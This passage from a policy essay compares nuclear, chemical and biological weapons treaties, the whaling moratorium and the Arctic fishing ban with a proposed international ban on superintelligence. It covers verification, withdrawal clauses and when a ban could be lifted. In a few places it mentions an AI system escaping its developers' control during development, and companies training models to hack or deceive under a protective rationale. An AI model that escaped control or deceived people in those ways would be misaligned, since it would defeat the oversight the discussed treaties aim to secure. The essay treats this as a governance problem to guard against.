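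Before the bombing in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. The agency thinks more than 200 kg is still at one site but does not know how much survived in total. It also does not know exactly where one enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Iran declared the plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started.

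A second war began in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but nowhere else, and in November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out diversion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At the board's November meeting, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's nuclear chief replied on 29 November that inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the agency condemned the attacks. Iran also accuses the IAEA's director of passing information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. True or not, the accusation shows why a government that fears an attack may not want inspectors to know where everything is.

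The draft US–China AI agreement would allow strikes on data centres as a last resort. Strikes would destroy the chips, but they could also end inspections, and copies of the models might already be elsewhere.

### The 2026 review conference

NPT parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt documents only by consensus. In May 2026 they failed to agree on one for the third time in a row, and they will not try again until 2031. The final draft said that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on naming Iran, but Iran refused to be named and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president never put the draft to the parties. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural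 decision on improving the reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The failure did not change any country's legal obligations, because the NPT no longer needs renewal. It originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of parties had to choose between extending it for fixed periods and extending it forever. In 1995 they made it permanent, in exchange for promises that included finishing the test-ban treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons could then no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse if the nuclear powers did not disarm. But if the NPT had needed consensus to continue, disputes over Ukraine, the Middle East and Iran would probably have ended it by now.

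### Leaving for "extraordinary events"

Most nuclear treaties let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give notice and explain its reasons. Other states can protest or impose sanctions, but they cannot block the withdrawal under the treaty.

| Treaty | Intended duration | Notice | How it ended or who left |
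|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, permanent since 1995 | 3 months | North Korea announced withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Expired in February 2026 |

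Iran is still a party to the NPT, but it may be the next state to use the treaty's withdrawal clause. Members of its parliament have registered ten proposals to withdraw, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. The chairman of the relevant committee said in late November that parliament would act quickly once the state decided, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, which no nuclear-armed state has signed, would be harder for a country in Iran's position to leave. It requires 12 months' notice, and a state in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

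The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. Each side feared that a rival with good defences could attack without worrying about retaliation, and would have built more missiles to overwhelm those defences. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, as the treaty allowed. He cited the end of the Cold War and the danger of missiles from terrorists or "rogue" states, and did not accuse Russia of cheating. Russia responded the day after the treaty ended in June 2002 by announcing that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

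New START could end without either side withdrawing. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* explains that a further limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, prevented either side from keeping a large reserve that it could use to quickly exceed the treaty's limits.

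The treaty also allowed 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the Covid pandemic and Russia refused to resume them in 2023, according to To Vima's *New START nuclear treaty set to expire raising global concerns*. The parties had already used their one permitted extension in 2021. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after expiry. President Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told an interviewer "if it expires, it expires", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. He wanted a better agreement, and his administration wanted one that included China, which had roughly 600 warheads and no treaty limit on them. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty lapsed on 5 February without an American reply to Putin. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps long-range nuclear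 weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm* reported in late October that the Kremlin was still calling for talks on a replacement.

None of these endings followed from a finding that the weapons had become less dangerous. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that sets criteria for when its goal has been met and the whole treaty can end. They mostly cover what happens when one party wants to leave early. A scientific-consensus condition would therefore be new to nuclear arms control, and an ordinary withdrawal clause could undermine it. A government that failed to persuade the experts could declare an extraordinary event, wait a few months and go ahead with the restricted work.

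Leaving out the withdrawal clause would help somewhat. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally cannot quit a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A narrow exception covers an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a country outside an AI agreement might trigger this exception by gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. However, governments may refuse to sign a treaty that is so hard to leave, and a legal argument would not stop a great power that wanted to break out.

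### How far AI resembles nuclear material

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA. Defenders of the comparison point mainly to hardware, because the chips that Scher and colleagues would track are scarce and specialised, much like enrichment plants. Finke adds that states accepted unprecedented inspections under the NPT because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk, and might accept them again if they feared AI as much.

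Critics answer that the important part of AI is knowledge rather than hardware. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so non-proliferation would be very hard to enforce. They also think concentrating AI in a few hands would make society more fragile.

| | Weapons-grade material | AI chips | Models and algorithms |
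|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A few large plants | A few factories | Any copy, or a good idea |
| Amount that matters | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls as algorithms improve | One copy |
| Evidence of misuse | Missing material, telltale particles | Power use and heat, which legal work also produces | Often none |
| Getting rid of it | Inspectors can watch a country dilute uranium | Inspectors can watch a country destroy chips | Nobody can prove that all copies are gone |

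The comparison is weakest in the second row. The IAEA has used nearly the same significant quantities for decades. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume the compute needed for training does, 25 kg would become about 100 grams after five years, and no accounting system could keep track of it. Their draft restricts research for this reason, on a far larger scale than the NPT ever had to.

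Theft is also more serious for AI than for nuclear weapons. Libya could not turn Khan's designs into a weapon without material, machines and years of skilled work. Someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it.

Chips are easier to restrict than nuclear material in one respect. Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, but chips wear out, so a hidden stockpile of chips would shrink if inspectors controlled new production. Better algorithms could make up for the lost computing power, though.

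Speed is another problem for an agency modelled on the IAEA. In Iran's case, more than seven years passed between the first unanswered questions and the referral. Such delays are sometimes tolerable because enriching uranium and building a bomb take a long time, but a hidden cluster of AI chips could break the draft agreement's training limit within weeks.

The NPT's bargain may be harder to repeat than its inspections. Countries that gave up the bomb could still have nuclear power, but the most capable AI systems are commercially valuable in themselves, so countries would lose more by giving them up. An agreement that let American companies keep their best models while others stopped would resemble the NPT without its promise of disarmament, and China would have little reason to sign it. The US–Soviet treaties are a better model for the two leading powers because they set equal limits for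 both sides, though even these treaties lasted only as long as both governments wanted them.

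## The biological and chemical weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban germs and poisons according to what people intend to use them for. Nuclear inspectors count a few scarce materials, but counting would not work here because vaccine laboratories grow bacteria that could also serve as weapons, and factories make phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, by the million tonnes for plastics. The biological convention has no inspectors, while the chemical convention has an organisation that carries out inspections, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what verification adds.

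### Banning a purpose

Parties to the biological convention may never develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The chemical convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the types and quantities must fit the purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and policing. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but the convention bans its use as a method of warfare.

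Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. As CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, it covers even undiscovered germs, whereas a list of banned germs would always be out of date. The rule also mentions quantities, which inspectors can check. A cancer laboratory could reasonably hold a few milligrams of the poison ricin, but not a tonne.

Neither convention has an end date or sets conditions for lifting its ban. They have little need for either, because they allow peaceful uses of biology and chemistry in medicine and industry. A ban on superintelligence would forbid peaceful uses as well, so people would keep pressing to end it. Both conventions have the usual clause letting a party withdraw over "extraordinary events", but no party has used it.

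The convention's exception for "protective" work leaves a loophole. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. The US government said it was studying threats in order to defend against them, but critics thought the bomb breached the convention. An AI company that trained a model to hack or deceive could give the same explanation, which might well be true.

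### The Soviet programme

The biological convention took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official documents. By 1975 it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for military use.

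Defectors later said that many Soviet officials believed the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The lack of inspectors let the Soviet Union cheat. If the officials' belief was sincere, it also did harm by leaving the Americans with no good way to prove that they had stopped.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a party ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. Russia made the first such request in 2022, over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected it.

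The programme came to light mainly because insiders disclosed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the network's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In 1994 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

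This is mixed evidence for relying on whistleblowers, as Scher recommends for AI research. Insiders did expose the programme, but it took about 15 years even with tens of thousands of people working in it. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred people and finish in months.

### Attempts to add verification

In the 1990s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have made governments declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and admit visitors to them. The United States rejected the chairman's compromise text of about 200 pages in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's own biodefence work. The first argument has some force, because inspectors would have no stockpile to count. A tank that grows vaccine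 can also grow anthrax, a plant can clean it quickly, and a few cells are enough to start again.

Supporters replied that visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive even if some of it went undetected. Gan's model of an AI pause gives a similar result. The parties decide by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks, and the convention still has no inspectors 25 years later.

In 2022 the parties set up a new working group, which must report to a review conference in 2027. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no part of the report counts until everyone accepts all of it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks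 imploding". The last session runs for five days from 7 December.

If adopted, the draft would create a scientific advisory body, a scheme for cooperation between countries, and another working group to discuss verification, but no inspectorate. Governments still disagree over whether that group should consider legally binding measures. Iran and Russia raised objections in earlier sessions, but CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) also describes points in August on which the United States stood alone.

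Delegates agree that the scientific body's experts should serve in a personal capacity, but in August 2026 they had not settled what should happen to one who hides a conflict of interest. A year earlier they had debated what "consensus" would mean in the body's reports, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), and in August 2026 the chairman set the role of consensus aside as too divisive for the moment. This body would only give advice, and governments would argue far harder over the word if a scientific consensus could end a ban on superintelligence.

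### Inspecting the chemical industry

The chemical convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with lighter rules for the chemicals that industry uses more. The amounts for Schedules 2 and 3 and for other organic chemicals come from NACWC, the Indian agency that implements the convention.

| Group | Examples | Peaceful use | Yearly amount above which a site faces routine inspection |
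|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Very little | Any declared site, and no country may hold more than 1 tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and some inks | Moderate | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Very large | 200 tonnes |

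Inspectors use the lists to decide where to look. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is on none of them, but a bomb filled with chlorine is still a chemical weapon.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their chemical plants every year, and the treaty's implementing body, the OPCW, chooses some to inspect. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention, which gives chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

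Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The nuclear test-ban treaty instead requires a majority in favour. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector, considers challenge inspections the most significant part of the convention, yet no country is known to have requested one. A government that wrongly accused a rival would look foolish, and it might have to reveal how it got its information. An AI agreement should probably rely more on random inspections, which don't require a government to accuse anyone.

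### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden ones

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline. But inspectors can only verify the destruction of weapons that a country declares. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

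Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. According to HSToday, the OPCW's Executive Council concluded that Syria could not have declared and destroyed its whole stockpile.

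Russia protected Syria for years, and in 2017 it vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW team that the Security Council had created in 2015 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The parties to the convention got around the veto in June 2018 by voting to give the OPCW that job. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. Syria's new government, which took power after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, has promised to help find whatever remains of the chemical weapons program.

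Each convention failed to stop a determined government. But the chemical inspectors did remove most of Syria's weapons, and they gathered evidence that other governments could act on within a few years. Syria was an easier case than the Soviet Union because it was much weaker and because its chemical attacks left victims and samples. A secret AI project might leave no such traces before it succeeded.

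### How scientific advice changed the lists

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 independent experts, who may serve at most two consecutive three-year terms. The board makes no decisions. It reports to the Director-General, who passes its reports to the Executive Council with his own response (Tang and Curty, 2019, *Briefing to States Parties*). After the Salisbury poisoning, the Director-General asked the board on 30 April 2018 for advice on new nerve agents and told it to brief governments before the Council met in July. Twelve members volunteered for the work.

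Novichoks were already illegal as weapons, because the ban covers any toxic chemical. But they were not on the lists, so governments did not have to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals. The lists had never changed since 1997. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records how the first proposal went through:

1. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents on 16 October 2018.
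2. The Director-General informed all parties and sent them a technical evaluation in December.
3. The Executive Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019.
4. One party objected within the 90 days allowed. Without that objection, the change would have passed automatically.
5. The annual conference of all parties adopted it on 27 November 2019.

Russia had made a rival proposal. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes how Russia revised it after the Director-General's evaluation and talks with the three other governments. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on the same day. The technical evaluation gave governments with very poor relations something to negotiate over, although it surely helped that each side got its own list adopted.

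Changes to the lists bind every party 180 days after official notice, without ratification, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The 2019 changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning. The objection caused about eight months of that delay. It could not have blocked the changes permanently, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

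### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. A protocol to the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons forbids countries to use lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness or to transfer them to anyone. At the time the United States was developing portable lasers that could blind, and a Chinese company was advertising one for export. Sweden, Switzerland and the Red Cross had campaigned for a ban, and the Pentagon dropped its opposition weeks before the negotiations ended.

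The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors and does not prohibit research or production. Armies could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. They lost little by accepting the ban, because the weapon had limited military value and they feared facing it themselves. Nobody has deployed superintelligence either, but governments expect far more from it than they did from blinding lasers. A ban only on its use would also come too late if the system escaped control during development.

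### Rules based on intent, capability or inputs

A ban based on purpose suits the misuse of AI better than loss of control. The biological convention already obliges governments to stop people from making germ weapons, with or without AI. But a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would be just as dangerous if they had meant well, so ControlAI's British draft rules out good intentions as a defence. Checking whether the amount of compute fits the stated purpose is more useful. Developers could declare what each large training run is for, and regulators could ask why a system for reading X-rays needs 10²⁶ FLOP. This would do little to restrain developers of general-purpose models, who can justify almost any scale.

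Rules based on capability can come too late for AI. Chemists can measure how poisonous a compound is from a tiny sample, before anyone makes a tonne of it, but a dangerous AI may already exist by the time anyone can test it. Capability tests are therefore better suited to deciding which models people may release or run than which ones they may train.

The draft US–China agreement relies mostly on limiting inputs and is structured much like the chemical convention. Its training limits serve the same purpose as the convention's schedules. Its general ban on working towards superintelligence covers projects that stay under those limits, much as the convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon even though chlorine isn't on the schedules. But the training limits would have to be lowered often as algorithms improved, and either country could veto each reduction.

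The chemical convention offers a better procedure, in which a technical change passes unless a member country objects, and if one does, the members vote. The Novichok case suggests this could still take two years, so the Director-General's emergency limits would have to last until the vote rather than lapse after 30 days. The United States and China might refuse to let other countries outvote them on AI, although both accept that they can be outvoted on chemicals.

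## The whaling moratorium and the Arctic fishing ban

Two agreements on hunting and fishing at sea make lifting their bans depend on science, whereas the biological and chemical weapons conventions set no conditions for lifting theirs. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, a body of governments, halted commercial whaling subject to a scientific review. By 1993 its scientists had worked out how to set safe catches, but the halt is still in force. A newer agreement bars commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, where nobody has ever fished commercially, while scientists find out whether the fish could support it.

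### The 1982 clause

Governments created the Commission in 1946 to conserve whales so that whaling could develop in an orderly way, according to the convention's preamble (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946). For decades its quotas were far too high. By 1982 many of its members no longer hunted whales. Hammond and Donovan, who both worked on the Commission's science, say another reason for the halt was that the methods of the time were too uncertain to produce safe catch limits.

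The whaling moratorium is paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, the binding list of rules attached to the convention. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* sets commercial catch limits for all stocks at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". The provision "will be kept under review, based upon the best scientific advice". The Commission had to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest. The paragraph does not specify what finding would end the ban.

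Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes cast. The 1982 decision passed by 25 votes to 7, one vote more than it needed. The same threshold now keeps the ban in place, because the catch limit stays at zero until three-quarters of those voting agree to change it. If all 89 current members voted, lifting the ban would take 67 votes, so 23 countries could block the change.

A member of the International Whaling Commission can exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within a fixed period, usually 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling moratorium in 1982. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds. Norway and Russia have kept theirs. The right to object made it easier for whaling countries to stay in the Commission, but it also meant that the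 ban did not bind some of the countries it was aimed at.

### How the scientists would set a catch

The Commission's earlier method, adopted in 1975, worked badly when data were poor. Holt's *Dealing in Whales* describes how it applied to minke whales in the north-east Atlantic, Norway's main hunting area. The catch limit depended on whether several years of catch and hunting effort data showed a trend in the number of whales. Noisy data can show no trend even while a stock is shrinking, so poor data tended to favour the hunters.

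The Scientific Committee, which advises the Commission, started again. Several teams designed competing methods and tested them on computer-simulated whale populations over 100 years. The teams knew the true number of whales in each simulation, so they could check whether a method protected the stock when surveys overcounted, whalers had reported only half of their past catches, or an epidemic killed half the population. The work took eight years and produced the Revised Management Procedure, which needs only the history of catches and regular surveys with their margins of error.

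At its centre is a formula:

Catch limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

Here P is the number of whales alive, D is that number as a share of the population before whaling, and μ measures how fast the stock can grow. The limit is zero if D is 0.54 or less. The table shows the results for a stock that originally had 100,000 whales, with μ set at 0.02.

| Whales alive | Share of original stock | Yearly catch limit |
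|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 2,760 |
| 80,000 | 80% | 1,248 |
| 60,000 | 60% | 216 |
| 54,000 or fewer | 54% or less | 0 |

Because nobody knows the true values of D and μ, the program tries many combinations, gives more weight to those that fit the surveys, and calculates a catch limit for each. It then ranks these limits from lowest to highest and takes the one about 41% of the way up. Precise surveys produce limits that lie close together, but imprecise ones lower the result because they leave open the possibility that the stock is badly depleted. With no surveys, the program treats every value of D between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and 54% of the calculated limits are zero, so the final catch limit is also zero.

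A country that wanted to keep hunting would also have to keep surveying whales, because if eight years pass without a new survey, the limit starts to fall by 20 percentage points a year until it reaches zero. The International Whaling Commission chose a cautious setting that aims to keep each stock at about 72% of its original size in the long run. A later Commission resolution added that the limit covers every death that people cause, including whales that drown in fishing nets or collide with ships, so whalers could take only what was left.

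### The science advanced and the ban stayed

In 1990 the Committee estimated that about 760,000 minke whales lived in the Southern Ocean, and it later put the number at about 515,000 for the years 1992 to 2004. The zero catch limit applied to minke whales, which were numerous by either estimate, as well as to Antarctic blue whales, which were still at a tiny fraction of their original number.

In 1993 the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the new procedure, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service, an American agency that had it peer-reviewed separately. The Commission did not adopt it that year, and the Committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994. Its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) lists what the scientists had delivered by then, including minimum data standards, survey guidelines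 and full documentation of the program.

According to the International Whaling Commission's press release on its 1994 meeting, members would not consider any catch limit above zero until they had settled several other issues, including a system of inspectors and observers. At the same meeting, they created a sanctuary around Antarctica that bans commercial whaling regardless of the condition of the stocks. The sanctuary covered the feeding grounds of the minke whales that Japan most wanted to hunt.

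The Commission's own experts agreed unanimously on how to calculate a safe catch, which is about as close as any of these precedents comes to meeting a scientific-consensus condition. The Committee would still have had to apply the method to each stock. Lifting the moratorium also required a three-quarters vote, in effect a broad-support condition, and this was never met.

Negotiators worked on the inspection system for more than a decade. They disagreed about who should pay for observers, how to trace whale meat to its source and whether to regulate the way whales are killed. A working group was still trying to finish the package in June 2005, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005). In 2006 the Commission acknowledged an impasse. That year a resolution calling the moratorium no longer necessary passed by 33 votes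 to 32, far short of the majority needed to change the Schedule. In 2010 members failed to agree on a compromise that would have allowed limited whaling for ten years.

### How three countries kept whaling

Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium and sets its own limits for minke whales. In 1995 the International Whaling Commission called on Norway to stop immediately, while the Scientific Committee was still working towards an agreed estimate of the stock. A country that applies a scientific rule on its own can also choose how cautious the rule is. Norway bases its limits on the Committee's procedure, but it has since aimed to keep the stock at 60% of its original size rather than 72%, which permits larger catches.

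Iceland did not object in 1982, so it was bound by the moratorium. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). According to the Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002), Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while negotiations on the management scheme were making progress. The promise would no longer hold if the Commission completed the scheme but failed to lift the moratorium within a reasonable time. Sweden and others objected to the reservation. Iceland resumed whaling in 2006, the year the negotiations stalled.

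Iceland's whalers now face more trouble from the market than from the International Whaling Commission. Iceland had no whale hunt in 2024 or 2025, partly because demand was weak, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). A ship went out again in June 2026, and Iceland's marine research institute advised catching no more than 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales. The government has announced a bill for next spring that could permanently end commercial whaling, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

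Japan used a different exemption. The 1946 convention lets any government issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research, and it requires the whalers to process the carcasses, so Japan could sell the meat. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over its Antarctic programme, which had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005. In March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research". The judges accepted that the programme involved some science but found that its design was not reasonable for its stated aims. For example, Japan had planned to take up to 50 humpback and 50 fin whales a year to study how species compete. It took no humpbacks and very few fin whales, yet it did not revise the research plan.

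Japan skipped one Antarctic season and then returned with a new programme that killed 333 minke whales a year. A research exemption is therefore hard to police when each government approves its own research. The draft US–China AI agreement would close this gap by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a developer's medium-sized training runs.

At the September 2018 meeting in Brazil, Japan proposed a committee on sustainable whaling and a lower voting threshold. According to Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada*, changing the rules would have required a simple majority instead of three-quarters. The proposal lost 41 to 27, short of even a simple majority, but a Brazilian official warned that the lower threshold could have let Japan gather enough allies to end the moratorium at a later meeting. Japan left the Commission on 30 June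 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It has stopped killing whales in the Antarctic and now hunts only in its own waters, so its departure was not clearly worse for whales.

The ban has nevertheless held fairly well. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), which campaigns against whaling, counted 38,539 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986, or about 1,200 a year. In the early 1960s, whalers killed more than 60,000 a year. Part of that decline came before the moratorium, because whalers had run out of whales worth hunting.

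### A broken promise or a change of values

Whaling countries say that the other members changed the conditions for lifting the moratorium. The 1982 clause mentioned only scientific advice. The scientists gave unanimous advice, and the majority then demanded an inspection system that it never finished negotiating. The best evidence for this complaint is the Antarctic sanctuary, which bans hunting however many whales there are. Whaling countries also argue that a convention written to make orderly whaling possible gives no grounds for a permanent ban on moral principle.

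Opponents of whaling can reply that the clause only required the Commission to review the evidence and consider other limits. It did both, and members remained free to vote no. There was also good reason to demand inspectors. In late 1993 the Russian scientist Alexei Yablokov revealed that Soviet fleets had for decades killed far more whales than they reported. The unreported catch later turned out to be about 180,000 whales. A procedure that relies on catch records and enforces a quota needs someone to check what the ships bring in. Whaling countries that resisted outside controls caused some of the delay.

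Values also changed. The British government still calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, an objection that applies however many whales there are. Many people who felt the same way in 1982 supported a clause about science because it was the version that could win three-quarters of the votes.

The opponents have the better legal case, because the clause never guaranteed that the ban would end if whale stocks were found to be healthy. But it did give whaling countries reason to expect that science would decide the matter, when many of the voting members would have opposed lifting the ban whatever the science showed. The 2025 superintelligence statement is more explicit on this point, since it makes public support a separate condition.

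Governments' votes in the Commission can also be a poor measure of public support. Antigua and Barbuda has never had a commercial whaling industry, but it regularly proposes steps towards lifting the moratorium. Asked in 2024 whether Japan was getting something in return for its aid, the country's commissioner pointed to more than $200 million over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?" In a 2026 poll described in OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, 64% of the country's citizens opposed commercial whaling and 68% did not know that their government supported it. The poll came from a conservation group, which may have influenced the questions, but the gap between public opinion and the government's position is large.

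Antigua and Barbuda tried again at the meeting in Hobart, Australia, that ended on 2 October 2026, with a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path towards commercial whaling. Grenada, which had not sponsored the text, had it removed from consideration on the last day, according to Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. At the same meeting, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed, Rhein-Zeitung reported. The three-quarters requirement protects existing rules. It has preserved the moratorium for 40 years and has let a minority block the sanctuary for more than 20.

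### Banning a fishery before it exists

The international waters of the central Arctic Ocean cover about 2.8 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the Mediterranean. Ice used to cover them all year. Part of the area is now open water in summer, and fish may move north as the sea warms. In 2008 the US Congress called for a treaty to keep fishing fleets out until scientists knew more. David Balton, who chaired the negotiations for the United States, gives this history in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working* (2026).

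The five countries with Arctic coasts around the area (Canada, Denmark on behalf of Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States) agreed on a declaration in 2015. They then brought in China, the European Union, Iceland, Japan and South Korea, which have large fishing fleets or nearby waters. All ten signed the treaty in October 2018, and it could take effect only after all of them ratified it. A similar rule has kept the nuclear test ban out of force since 1996, but all ten parties ratified the fishing agreement in less than three years, and it took effect on 25 June 2021.

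The Arctic fishing ban was unusually easy to accept. No company had ships, workers or loans that depended on Arctic catches, and the treaty describes commercial fishing there as unlikely to become viable soon. Balton thinks each side also gained something. The United States limited foreign fishing near Alaska, while China, Japan and South Korea won recognition as countries with a say in the Arctic. Whalers, by contrast, had been asked to give up their living, and Norway and Japan fought for decades to keep whaling.

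The treaty text, published as Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, sets out how commercial fishing could begin:

1. The parties run a joint programme of research and monitoring, and their scientists meet at least every two years.
2. The parties themselves also meet every two years. They consider whether the number and movements of the fish would support a sustainable fishery, and what fishing would do to the ecosystem.
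3. If they are satisfied, they decide whether to negotiate a new organisation to manage fishing in the area.
4. Once those talks have begun and the parties have agreed on ways to keep the stocks sustainable, they may set interim rules that allow some fishing before the organisation exists.

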